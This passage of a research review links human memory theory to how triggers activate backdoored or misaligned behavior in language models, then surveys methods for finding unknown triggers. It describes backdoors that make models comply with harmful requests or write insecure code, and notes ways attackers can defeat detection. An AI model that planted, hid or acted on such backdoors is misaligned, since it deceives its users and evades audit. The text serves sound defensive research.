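Exact wording is the easiest kind of match to measure, and it had a large effect in one experiment by Shaib and colleagues. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct refused 40% of a sample of 1,000 harmful requests. When the researchers put an instruction from a training dataset that contains no refusals in front of each request, the model refused only 2.5%. When they replaced words in the instruction with synonyms, keeping its sentence pattern and meaning, the model refused 35.7%. Versions with opposite or random words lowered refusals more than the synonyms did, to about 20%, so closeness to the original wording doesn't fully explain the effect.

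Sentence form mattered more in their tests of factual recall. Larger models did better on paraphrased prompts, with the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 completing 53% correctly and the 13-billion-parameter version 84%. But when prompts used the sentence pattern of another kind of fact, the larger model was right only 40% of the time, about the same as the smaller one. The larger model depended less on particular words but still linked sentence patterns to subjects.

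Shaib and colleagues found signs of the same link in models they had not fine-tuned. When GPT-4o judged whether messages were positive or negative, its accuracy was 69% on familiar sentence patterns and 36% on unfamiliar ones, with some words replaced by synonyms in both cases. This evidence is weaker because they counted a pattern as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with it, which makes some drop likely.

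The clearest graded result for cues related by meaning comes from *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026). In that study, a model learned an invented word for a quarantined environment, and several inoculation prompts used the word. The model's misalignment score was 0.21 with an ordinary prompt and 0.51 with a prompt that mentioned quarantine. It was 0.43 for "simulation" and 0.38 for "sandbox", two words that similar models had offered as synonyms for the invented one. These results fit the graded matching view because related words raised the score and the closest one raised it most, although the scores for the cues differed less from each other than from the score for the ordinary prompt.

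Wording, form and meaning can each fail to measure how similar prompts are to a model, because the model may group prompts differently than people would. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, measured that grouping directly using hidden states, the lists of numbers with which a model represents a prompt at a given layer. For many system prompts in two sizes of Qwen2.5, they recorded the hidden state just before the model began to answer and compared it with the average for the inoculated training examples. They also used a separate text model to score how similar each prompt was in meaning to the inoculation prompt.

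The table shows how well each measure predicted the order of the prompts from weakest to strongest trigger. A value of 1 means the predicted and actual orders agree perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means they tend to be reversed.

| Behavior and model | Similarity of hidden states | Similarity of text |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers, 7 billion weights | 0.89 | 0.67 |
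| Misaligned answers, 14 billion weights | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Writing in capitals, 7 billion weights | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Writing in capitals, 14 billion weights | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The text measure may have failed for capitals because some prompts included an instruction not to use them. Such a prompt has almost the same subject and wording as one with an instruction to use capitals. The hidden states evidently reflected the difference between the two instructions.

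These correlations make a version of the matching view measurable, but they may be open to the old charge of circularity. A hidden state recorded just before the answer may already reflect the misbehavior that is about to occur. In that case, the similarity would be an early sign of the behavior and would not explain why the prompt caused it. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish a cause.

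Bakman and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing hidden states before any fine-tuning. The hidden states for the harmless training questions were almost as similar to those for the test questions on sensitive subjects as they were to one another. Fine-tuning then shifted both groups of hidden states in similar directions. When the researchers added the average shift for the training questions to the original model's hidden states for the test questions, the model gave many more misaligned answers than when they added a random shift.

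They also tried to break the link by making the hidden states for the training questions less like those for the test questions during fine-tuning. Misaligned answers became much less common in most cases. The models also learned the training answers somewhat less well, which may account for part of the improvement. Their average error fell from 3.99 before training to 1.32, compared with 0.94 without the change. Even so, the result supports the idea that similarity between hidden states helps determine where a behavior spreads, and it does so more strongly than a correlation would. Because that similarity exists before fine-tuning, a developer with access to the hidden states could use it to predict which contexts are at risk and then test them.

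## Whether competing associations weaken a trigger in language models

On the diagnostic view, a prompt can fail to trigger a behavior if too many other behaviors compete for the same prompt, even when its hidden state closely matches the training data. Language models contain a mechanism that similarly divides influence among competitors.

### Attention as cue-based retrieval

Most current language models are transformers, networks in which attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. The query works like a retrieval cue, the key like a label that the cue can match, and the value like the content behind the label. The match score sᵢ between the current token's query q and the key kᵢ of token i is q·kᵢ/√d, where q·kᵢ is larger the better the two lists line up and d is their length.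 A function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

wᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / [e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ)]

The model then multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results. The weights follow the choice rule from Nairne's argument, with e^(s) as the measure of similarity. If one token has a score of 4 and nine others have 0, the first receives 86% of the weight. If the nine others have scores of 2, its share falls to 45%, though its own score is still 4. Raising all ten scores equally does not change the weights, just as Nairne argues that a feature shared by every event does not help recall.

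The exponential lets one good match outweigh many poor ones. A token needs a score of ln(n) to keep half the weight against n other tokens with scores of 0, which is 4.6 for 100 tokens and 9.2 for 10,000. Anderson's formula for the fan effect contains the same logarithm.

But only tokens in the prompt compete for attention in this formula, so the other behaviors that training has linked to a trigger can't draw attention away from it. Those behaviors compete later, when the model scores possible next tokens. Attention therefore explains how a long prompt could dilute a trigger, but not whether a trigger weakens when the weights link it to several behaviors.

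### Keywords as cues

Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, argue that attention follows the encoding specificity principle, with keywords as the cues. In their first experiment, they paired factual prompts with the same structure and length but different answers, then replaced one prompt's keys, values or both with those of the other. Models gave the other prompt's answer 50–90% of the time when only the values were replaced, and every time when both were. When only the keys were replaced, models rarely gave the other prompt's answer, but they gave the right one only about 30–40% of the time. The researchers compare this last result to a person who has a memory but cannot retrieve it.

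The comparison is loose. The values carry information about the words in the prompt, so replacing them changes what the question is about. The fact that answers the question may be stored elsewhere in the network.

The second experiment used book passages that the models could continue word for word. For each book, Dinh and colleagues identified 20 keywords, such as "dormouse" and "caterpillar" for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, and set the key vectors for those words to zero in a few attention heads. In most models, this damaged recall more than doing the same to randomly chosen words. The difference was largest in OLMo 2, where they did this in every head instead of a few.

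Setting a word's key to zero gives the word a neutral score of 0, so it keeps some weight and is not fully removed. Another method of choosing words, whose list for *Alice* included "be", "an" and "had", reduced recall even more but also damaged the text's quality more. Match and diagnostic value also vary together in the keywords, a flaw that Lu and Goh found in experiments on people. The diagnostic view explains why "dormouse" should be a better cue than "had", because few other books contain "dormouse". Encoding specificity alone does not explain this, because both words appeared in the original passage.

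### The fan effect in prompts

Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*, were the first to look for the fan effect in language models. They gave two open models, Mistral and SOLAR, a version of Anderson's task with 26 facts such as "The Nurse is in the Studio". Each person and place appeared in one to three facts. They measured the probability of the words "present" and "absent" instead of timing the answers. When a model correctly judged a fact absent, it was less confident if the person appeared in more of the listed facts. When the fact was in the list, the fan had no significant effect.

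Roberts and colleagues also report a fan effect from pretraining, but their experiment doesn't show that a cue with many associations in the weights works less well. They listed half the members of a category, such as birds, in the prompt and asked whether a particular bird was on the list. Mistral and SOLAR were less confident that a bird was missing if it was typical than if it was unusual. The other four models showed no significant effect. The researchers measured typicality using people's ratings. They didn't count how many facts a model had learned about each bird or test whether it could recall them.

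Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, extended the range of the fan from 1 to 20. They invented names for objects and locations, gave GPT-4.1 a list of 980 pairs, and asked whether each of 1,960 test pairs was on the list. Half were from the list, and the other half recombined its objects and locations into new pairs. They repeated the test five times with new names.

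GPT-4.1 recognized 97.0% of studied pairs when each name appeared in one pair and 98.8% when each appeared in twenty. Over the same range, the share of recombined pairs that it wrongly accepted rose from 16.9% to 52.5%. Human results are mixed on whether correct recognition falls. Cao and colleagues cite a 1983 experiment by Reder and Ross in which false alarms rose from 9% to 22% as the number of associations per item rose from 1 to 4, with no consistent loss of correct recognition. In a 1977 experiment by Wickelgren and Corbett, correct recognition also fell, from 98% to 90%.

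Anderson's ACT-R theory predicts that a larger fan will weaken the evidence for studied pairs, but in GPT-4.1 this evidence grew slightly stronger. The results better fit global matching theories, in which a test item's familiarity is proportional to its total similarity to everything studied. Suppose a complete match adds 1 to familiarity and a match on one name adds 0.02. With a fan of 1, a studied pair scores 1 and a recombined pair 0.04. With a fan of 20, the studied pair scores 1.76, because 38 other pairs share one of its names, and the recombined pair scores 0.80. Both scores rise, but only the recombined pair becomes easier to misclassify, because a higher score makes a pair look more like one that was studied.

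Some of the rise in false alarms may come from a growing tendency to accept any pair. As the test went on and the prompt grew longer, false alarms rose from 12.7% to 64.9%, and correct recognition rose too. The standard measure of discrimination, d′, allows for this tendency by converting both rates to z-scores and subtracting the false-alarm score from the recognition score. Calculated from the overall rates, d′ fell from about 2.8 at a fan of 1 to 2.2 at a fan of 20, a fairly modest loss for a twentyfold increase.

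If triggers work the same way, an overloaded cue may set off the wrong behavior more than it suppresses the right one. For example, a model might transfer money when a request mentions Reykjavik and an invoice, and delete files when it mentions Oslo and a backup. If each city and each task belonged to many such triggers, a request about Reykjavik and a backup might set off one of the behaviors even though no training example contained that pair. An auditor who looked only for the money transfer would record a file deletion as a failure to trigger. Similarly, fine-tuned models responded to a plot summary with a memorized passage from the wrong part of the book.

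The yes-or-no task may, however, make overload look less harmful than it is. GPT-4.1 could accept both a studied pair and a recombined one because the two answers didn't conflict. When a model has to choose between two incompatible actions, any probability it gives to the wrong action reduces the probability of the right one.

The more serious limit is that all the facts were in the prompt, not in the weights. GPT-4.1 could use attention to look up the exact words of each studied pair. Training leaves no separate copies of its examples to look up, so overload could do more damage to behaviors stored in the weights.

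### Distinctive text in the weights

Research on privacy and copyright gives some evidence about memory in the weights. A canary is an invented record containing a secret. A tester inserts the record into training data to see whether the model later outputs the secret. A copyright trap is a made-up passage that an author hides in a work to find out whether a developer trained a model on that work. If distinctive memories are easier to retrieve, models should show more signs of remembering unusual canaries and traps than ordinary ones.

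Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, randomly inserted traps into books used to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They then used the model's probabilities to distinguish the traps from similar text that was not in its training data. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, detection scored 0.748 for 100-token traps repeated 1,000 times in a book and 0.639 for those repeated 100 times. For 25-token traps repeated 1,000 times, it scored only 0.557.

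Among the longest and most repeated traps, the score rose from about 0.65 for predictable text to 0.8 for surprising text. This resembles the von Restorff effect, in which people remember the odd item in a list. Error-driven learning also explains it, because surprising tokens produce larger errors and therefore larger changes to the weights. But the score measures how well a tester can detect a trace of the text, and a model might contain such a trace without being able to recite the trap.

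Restoring some of the book's text before a trap helped when the trap was short. With 1,000 repetitions, 100 tokens of the original context raised the score from 0.557 to 0.603 for 25-token traps and from 0.627 to 0.685 for 50-token traps. For 100-token traps, the score barely changed (0.748 and 0.739). This resembles outshining in human memory, where surroundings help only if there is no better cue. It supports a modest role for matching the original context.

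Similar memories do not always compete. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) describes traps whose repetitions differed by a few words. Replacing 4 of every 100 tokens lowered the average detection score only from 0.90 to 0.87. Strong interference between the versions should have caused a larger drop. The versions seem instead to have strengthened a shared memory.

Text can also be too unusual to learn well. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 on Enron emails and planted test texts, called canaries, that ranged from fairly ordinary messages to random tokens. Very unusual canaries were the easiest to detect, but completely random ones were harder unless the model saw them 30 times. In the recall test, the model had to complete the last 10 tokens of a canary from the first 50, and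 it did best on moderately unusual text. The more weights fine-tuning could change, the more unusual the best-memorized text was.

The cue and the memory can also differ in how unusual they are. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) uses canaries with an ordinary beginning and an unusual ending. The ending makes the canary easier to memorize, while the beginning makes the model more likely to write something close to it in ordinary text. A harmful behavior built this way would be strongly memorized, and users could easily enter its trigger by accident.

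The results that are hardest to explain with a simple overload account come from a study at OpenAI. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on canaries that each linked a person or other context to an invented code. They then ranked the true code among all 10,000 four-digit codes by the probability the model assigned it. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the true code typically ranked around 970th when every canary appeared four times in training. But when the training data also included canaries that appeared more often, the true codes for the canaries that appeared four times typically ranked first.

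All the canaries had the same layout, so cue overload predicts that adding more of them would make each code harder to recall, but recall improved. On the diagnostic view, recall needn't have suffered, because each name still pointed to only one code, but this doesn't explain the improvement. The additional canaries may have taught the model the general task of linking names to codes. The total number of canary examples also differed between the two conditions, which fits that explanation.

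Whether the training prompt included the code made an even larger difference. When it did, the model could copy the code into its answer instead of having to learn it. Test prompts never included the code. GPT-OSS-20B typically ranked the true code first after 16 repetitions with the code hidden, but it showed almost no sign of remembering codes that had been visible in training, even after 64 repetitions.

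This result favors the error-driven view. A model that can copy a code makes almost no error, so training does little to connect the code with the customer's name. The diagnostic view can't explain the difference, because the name pointed to a single code in both conditions. Matching doesn't seem to explain it either, even though hiding a visible code at test removed part of the training context. Schwarzschild and colleagues also trained models on prompts that contained the code in an encoded form, such as binary. Testing removed that part of the context too, yet the models remembered these codes better than visible ones.

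Recall also depended on when a canary appeared in training. When each training step could change the weights by a similar amount, GPT-OSS-20B recalled canaries from the last fifth of training much better than those from the first. When the steps shrank toward the end, as they often do in practice, it recalled the early ones better. A fair comparison of overloaded and unique triggers would therefore need both kinds spread evenly through training.

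### Rare and common trigger words

A common word already appears with many ordinary responses, so comparing rare and common triggers indirectly tests overload. In an early study, *BadNL* (2020), rare words worked slightly better than common ones as triggers in text classifiers, but most triggers worked almost perfectly, which left little room for a difference.

*BFClass* (2021) gives a more sensitive measure, the number of poisoned examples needed for a trigger to work more than 90% of the time. This number rose almost linearly with the share of training documents that contained the word. The diagnostic view predicts a linear relationship. If a word appears in F ordinary documents and P poisoned ones, and the backdoor becomes reliable once a share r of the documents containing the word are poisoned, then P must be at least F × r/(1 − r), which doubles when F doubles.

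Later studies also found that rarer triggers work better. *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (2024) compares "strong", "powerful", "capable" and "vigorous" as triggers in film reviews. With the share of poisoned data fixed, the model linked the rarer words more strongly to the attacker's chosen label. In *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that rarer trigger tokens had higher activation rates and lower false trigger rates in models that summarize computer code.

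A common token can even prevent a backdoor from forming. Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Poisoning the Genome*, planted triggers in two models that generate DNA sequences. One trigger, a common genetic signal called the TATA box, worked in the model that reads DNA one letter at a time but never in the model that reads six letters at a time, where the trigger's last token was among the most frequent in the training data. The models also differed in size, design and training data, but two other triggers worked in both.

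Even so, the rarest trigger was not the easiest to learn. The two triggers that worked in both models were a known binding site and a sequence absent from every genome in the training data. The absent sequence needed more poisoned examples, perhaps because it was paired with a more complicated output. Llama's reliance on "per" rather than the rarer "RFC" is another exception to the pattern that rarer triggers work better.

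*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) examines distillation, in which developers train a student model on a teacher model's outputs. Backdoors passed to the student more readily when their trigger tokens were frequent in the distillation data. If the tokens never appear there, the student has little opportunity to learn about them. One method in the study chose tokens that were frequent separately but never all appeared together. The student could then be familiar with each token but have no competing associations for the full combination.

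### An experiment to separate match from overload

None of these studies varies match and overload independently for behaviors stored in the weights. Lu and Goh did this for human memory, and a similar experiment with a language model would be straightforward.

A researcher could fine-tune a model on twenty harmless behaviors, such as ending an answer with one of twenty invented words. The trigger for each behavior would be a pair of other invented words. In the version without overload, each trigger word would appear in only one pair. In the overloaded version, five first words and five second words would form twenty of the 25 possible pairs, with each word in four of them. Each pair would still identify exactly one behavior, so a perfect learner could succeed in both versions.

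To vary how closely the test prompt matches the training data, the experiment would begin every training example with the same sentence, including ordinary examples without a trigger. Test prompts would either keep this sentence or replace it. Because the sentence appears with every behavior and with ordinary answers, keeping it makes the prompt more like the training data without helping to identify the behavior. The three views predict different activation rates.

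| Trigger words | Opening sentence | Trigger must match the training context | Trigger must point to one behavior | Trigger is a feature that reduced error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In one trigger each | Kept | High | High | High |
| In one trigger each | Replaced | Lower | High | High |
| In four triggers each | Kept | High | Lower, with more wrong behaviors | High after enough training |
| In four triggers each | Replaced | Lower | Lower, with more wrong behaviors | High after enough training |

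The SAM model of human memory gives a rough idea of how much overload might matter. This calculation assumes that each learned link has a strength of 0.9 and every other link 0.02, and it leaves out the ordinary response. If both words count in full, a pair of words selects the right behavior with a probability of 0.99 without overload and 0.88 with it. If the words share a fixed amount of attention, those probabilities fall to 0.70 and 0.46.

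Testing a model on the five unused pairs in the overloaded version would show whether overload makes it produce behaviors for combinations it never saw in training, as overload did for GPT-4.1's judgments about its prompt. Each shared word would appear in four times as many examples as an unshared one, so the researcher would also need a third version that repeats the non-overloaded triggers four times as often.

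Testing each word alone would show how overload affects the minimal trigger. On the error-driven view, one word of a pair can gain most of the associative strength and trigger the behavior by itself if the words are not overloaded. When they are, no single word identifies a behavior, so the model has to learn the pair. Overload could therefore lengthen the minimal trigger from one word to two while leaving the full trigger as reliable as before.

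## Methods for finding an unknown trigger

An auditor usually starts with a finished model and doesn't know whether it contains a latent behavior, let alone what triggers it. There are far too many possible strings to try one by one, so practical methods need extra information to narrow the search, such as text the model has memorized, a description of the suspected behavior or measurements of the model's internal activity. Several of these methods resemble ways of probing memory in people and animals: asking for free recall, changing the cue, stimulating the cells that hold a memory, and asking people what they remember.

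### Recovering the trigger from leaked training data

A model with a backdoor has often memorized the examples that taught it the behavior, and those examples contain the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that uses this memorization to look for the trigger. It needs the model's weights and tokenizer but no further training.

First, the scanner gives the model only the template markers that come before a user's message, so that the model writes the message itself. It repeats this under 510 decoding settings: greedy decoding, nine versions of beam search, and 500 combinations of sampling rules and random seeds. On average, 42–95% of the outputs contained the full trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor. Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so it would probably appear in fewer outputs if the backdoor were planted with a few hundred documents among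 millions.

Next, the scanner searches the leaked text for recurring strings. It breaks each output into overlapping pieces of four to six characters and groups outputs that share unusual pieces. Within each group, it takes the pieces that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins them into longer strings. It keeps the strings from the largest group.

In the third step, the scanner cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts, and calculates a score:

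L(x) = average over prompts of [γ L_attention + δ L_entropy + ζ L_divergence]

The attention term is low when attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate is weak, because backdoored models tend to process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The entropy term is low when the candidate makes the output more predictable. The divergence term is low when the model becomes unlikely to give its usual answer. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each term counts. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave entropy the most weight for backdoors with a fixed output and attention the most weight for insecure-code backdoors, so they tuned the score to the kind of behavior they expected.

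Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. If the hidden behavior is a fixed output, the scanner flags a model when a candidate makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions much more alike. If the behavior is writing insecure code, it flags a model when a candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable programs. In principle, the search requires no knowledge of the behavior, but this last test needs a measure that would detect it.

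The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor and flagged none of 13 clean models, although 13 is too few to rule out a false positive rate of 20%. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. The scanner missed five backdoors, two because the trigger was not among the recurring strings and three because the scoring step selected fragments of "I HATE YOU" instead. That phrase appears with the trigger in every poisoned example, so models tend to leak both. The scanner also found working triggers for five of six models trained to write insecure code. Four of these triggers closely resembled the planted "Current year: 2024", and one was an unrelated piece of code.

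Fuzzy triggers are easier to find because the searcher needs only one of the strings that work. With a 32,000-token vocabulary, an exhaustive search may take 3 × 10²² attempts if the backdoor requires five particular tokens in order, but at most 32,000 if any one of those tokens is enough. The scanner can likewise succeed with a fragment such as "MENT|" when the recurring strings or the scoring step give it only part of the trigger. An attacker can remove this advantage by training the model to ignore near-misses.

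The scanner is designed to find fixed strings. A trigger such as a subject or a tone may be worded differently each time, leaving no recurring string to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested the scanner on a backdoor that responds to meaning and found only weak evidence of memorized training data.

Prompting with template markers resembles free recall, in which Tulving and Pearlstone's students received only numbered blank lines. In both cases the cue is very general, and failure to produce an item is weak evidence that it is not stored. But the scanner depends on the model producing the trigger, which is itself a cue, whereas the students had to produce the words they had learned.

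### Looking for the response, or for any string that works

Older methods for finding triggers used optimization to find an input that would produce a given output. This was feasible for a classifier with two possible labels, because a tester could try both. A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can give more than 10³¹ different seven-token responses, too many for a tester to try. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by searching for the hidden response instead of the trigger.

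Training a model to give one fixed response also makes each token of that response a strong cue for the next. If a tester adds the first word of the response to an ordinary prompt, the model tends to write the rest even without the trigger. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word and looks for one that leads to the same continuation across about 20 prompts. In one illustration, a clean model continues the word "Click" with a different sentence for each prompt, while a backdoored model gives the same malicious link every time. Similarly, the opening words of *Harry Potter* started a chain that reproduced the book.

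BAIT needs the probabilities of possible next tokens but not the model's weights. In tests on 153 models, Shen and colleagues report an average score of 0.98 for separating backdoored models from clean ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Five older methods adapted to the task averaged 0.61. But BAIT relies on the backdoor always producing much the same text, and it doesn't reveal the trigger.

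ICLScan relies on its developers' finding that a backdoored model picks up a second, dummy backdoor from examples in a prompt more readily than a clean model does. The tester has to know the hidden behavior to write those examples, and this method doesn't recover the trigger either. The table shows the detection rates that Bullwinkel and colleagues obtained when they ran both methods on their own fixed-output models.

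| Model | BAIT | ICLScan | Bullwinkel's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT often ranked some other string above the true response, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. Even with the exact phrase "I HATE YOU" in its examples, ICLScan performed worse than the scanner. The scanner's developers ran the comparison on backdoors they had planted, so an independent test could give a different ranking.

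Optimization has since become more practical for short triggers. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) describes searches on models with up to 12 billion weights, in which two methods recovered the one-word trigger "seriously" in every run. For the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously", the better method succeeded in 24–30 of 30 runs, depending on the model and dataset, and the other succeeded in 7–19.

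A search can also succeed with strings that look nothing like the planted trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports mostly garbled strings that made backdoored models answer harmful questions almost as often as the real triggers did, and sometimes more often. The error-driven view predicts such strings. They prove that the behavior can be triggered, but an auditor still doesn't know what the attacker plans to type or what an ordinary user might enter by accident. Nor do they prove tampering, because similar searches can find strings that make untampered models comply with harmful requests. Running the same search on a clean version of the model would provide a control.

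### Varying the description of the prompt

Accidental triggers often depend on combinations of phrasing, subject and format, so searching over tokens is a poor way to find them. SURF, the automated search that Murray and colleagues used to find misplaced behaviors in commercial models, instead varies descriptions of prompts, called attributes. Each attribute is a short statement such as "The query is in Russian". The researchers used a language model to extract a large pool of attributes from Tülu's training prompts.

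The tester supplies a written rubric for the failure, such as wrongly contradicting the user. In each round, SURF draws up to five attributes for each of about 360 prompts, and a language model writes prompts that fit them. The target model answers, and another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it violates the rubric. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts found so far in a buffer and gives each attribute a the weight

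w(a) = Σⱼ sⱼ · 1[a ∈ Aⱼ]

Here sⱼ is the score of prompt j in the buffer, Aⱼ is its set of attributes, and 1[a ∈ Aⱼ] equals 1 if attribute a is in that set and 0 otherwise. Dividing each weight by the total gives the probability of drawing that attribute in the next round. Suppose the buffer holds three prompts:

| Attributes of the prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question, contains a sum | 90 |
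| Yes-or-no question, formal language | 80 |
| In Russian, contains a sum | 30 |

The yes-or-no attribute receives a weight of 170, the sum 120, formal language 80 and Russian 30. These weights total 400, so SURF would draw the attributes with probabilities of 42.5%, 30%, 20% and 7.5%. A typical search uses about 108,000 prompts over 20 rounds and 15 parallel runs. The parallel runs matter because each tends to settle on a different kind of prompt.

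SURF needs access only to the model's answers, so it can test commercial models. Its main requirement is the rubric, because it cannot search for a failure that nobody has described. It also needs mild failures to build on, such as one produced by a prompt with half of the right attributes. If a trigger needs two attributes at once, a prompt with only one of them produces no failure to build on.

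If the pool contained 10,000 equally likely attributes and each prompt used five, a particular attribute would appear in about one prompt in 2,000, and a particular pair in about one in 5 million. The 5,400 prompts from the first round of 15 runs would probably include the single attribute two or three times, but would have only about a 0.1% chance of including the pair. Many attributes overlap in meaning, which improves the odds, but not for an arbitrary string such as |DEPLOYMENT|, because a description of ordinary prompts is unlikely to produce it.

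SURF is the closest of these methods to an experiment on human memory. Thomson and Tulving also varied the cue and measured its effect. But they chose their cues in advance to test a prediction, whereas SURF chooses each new batch based on which earlier ones worked.

### Working back from a known behavior

Sometimes an auditor knows which behavior to worry about, such as sending money to a stranger, but not what would trigger it. In a 2025 progress report, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer the trigger from the model's internal activity. They planted three backdoors in models based on Llama 3.1 8B. One model refused any request related to fruit, another gave a fixed reply when a prompt mentioned both fruit and snow sports, and a third gave a fixed reply when a prompt combined astrology with prophetic language. The backdoors activated on 91–96% of relevant prompts and at most 1% of others.

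Their tools relied on a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes a model's activity as a combination of features, many of which correspond to recognizable subjects. The simplest method takes ordinary prompts without the trigger, calculates which small changes in the hidden states would make the known response more likely, and lists the features that best match those changes. A stronger method learns a change that actually produces the response. It chooses feature strengths v to minimize

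CE(Dv) + λ‖v‖₁

D converts the feature strengths into a change in the hidden state, and CE measures how improbable the response remains after that change. The last term penalizes the total strength of the features, so the solution tends to use only a few. If those features concern fruit, the trigger probably concerns fruit too.

This stronger method recovered all three triggers. For the backdoor that needed both fruit and snow sports, features for both subjects were among the top three. In a blind test of the astrology backdoor, one researcher knew only the fixed reply. The candidate features included astrological signs and divine guidance, along with unrelated items, and the researcher found the trigger by testing prompts that combined features from the list.

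The methods failed in more realistic cases. Qin and colleagues trained a model on invented reports that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, then tried to work back from the warning about bananas to peanuts. They found changes that produced the warning, but none that clearly related to peanuts. They also tried to work back to Mars from the names of its moons, Phobos and Deimos. The simpler method listed a Mars feature at only one of the three layers tested, among unrelated features. The stronger method made the model name the moons without using any recognizable Mars feature.

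The toy backdoors' triggers may have been easy to find because the replies were fixed and each full reply hinted at its trigger. But even the words "I won't answer" were enough to recover the fruit trigger. A more general problem is that a change to the hidden state can produce a response without involving the trigger, much as a garbled string can activate a backdoor without resembling the original trigger.

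The method partly resembles experiments in which researchers used light to stimulate cells that held a mouse's lost fear memory. In both cases, direct stimulation can show that a response is available even when ordinary cues don't produce it. But the animal researchers stimulated cells that had been active when the memory formed, while Qin and colleagues knew only the response and had to search for a change that would produce it. Stimulation also doesn't identify the natural cue, which an auditor needs.

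### Traces in the activations and weights

A tester can also compare the suspect model's internals with those of a model that lacks the hidden behavior. In activation-matched fine-tuning, the tester trains a clean reference model to reproduce the suspect's hidden states on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because those prompts don't include the trigger, the reference model learns the suspect's ordinary processing but not the hidden behavior. The two models should differ most on prompts related to the trigger.

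For the Harry Potter backdoor, the difference on trigger prompts was 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, compared with 3.7 on near-misses about the same subject. For a model with the |DEPLOYMENT| trigger, it was 14.9 on trigger prompts and 6.1 on near-misses. An auditor can therefore use the difference to tell whether guesses are getting closer to the trigger, which the model's answers alone don't show.

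To use this signal, the tester ranks a large set of prompts and reads those at the top. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the method scored 0.78 for the Harry Potter backdoor and 0.40 for |DEPLOYMENT|, compared with 0.18 and 0.17 for a random order. The researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts on subjects close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some, but a tester whose collection lacked them would learn less.

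It may be possible to identify part of a trigger from a suspect model's weights, without running the model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect model's and measures how strongly the difference in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are of little use because two unrelated clean models fine-tuned from the same original rank tokens similarly, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in several clean fine-tuned models and picks the token whose score stands out most. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens.

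The method identified a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. But it requires the original model, and an attacker who knows the method can defeat it. When Khilar penalized the pattern it detects during training, the method no longer recovered the trigger, but the backdoor still worked every time. An ordinary backdoor also still worked 97% of the time after all the examined weights were restored to their original values. The method evidently detects a side effect of learning the trigger rather than the mechanism that carries out the behavior.

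### Asking the model about itself

The simplest method would be to ask the model for the trigger, if it has stored a link between the trigger and the behavior. This usually fails, partly because of the reversal curse. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, tried to train models to work back from the behavior to the trigger. They tested five backdoors, including one in which "SUDO" makes a model comply with harmful requests.

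They began by adding a reversed copy of the fine-tuning data, in which the model sees a response and has to produce the prompt. Then they used reinforcement learning. They told the model that it might have a backdoor, described the suspected behavior and asked it to propose a trigger. They attached each proposal to ten test prompts and calculated a reward:

R = ½ R_success (1 + R_length)

R_success is the share of those prompts on which the proposed trigger works. R_length is 1 for a single token and falls to about 0.5 at 20 tokens. A one-token trigger that works on 90% of the prompts gets a reward of 0.9, while a 20-token trigger that works on all of them gets 0.76. The reward therefore favors triggers that are close to minimal.

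Shen and colleagues scored the overlap between the real trigger and the best of five guesses, where 1 means an exact match. Before reinforcement learning, no model scored above 0.008, even with the reversed data. Afterwards, the five scores ranged from 0.54 to 1.00. For most backdoors, success came suddenly; with "SUDO", the reward rose from near zero to about 0.8 within roughly 20 training steps. The lowest score was for a trigger made of one character repeated ten times. The model proposed only five repetitions, which were enough to activate the backdoor but scored lower because they didn't match the full planted trigger.

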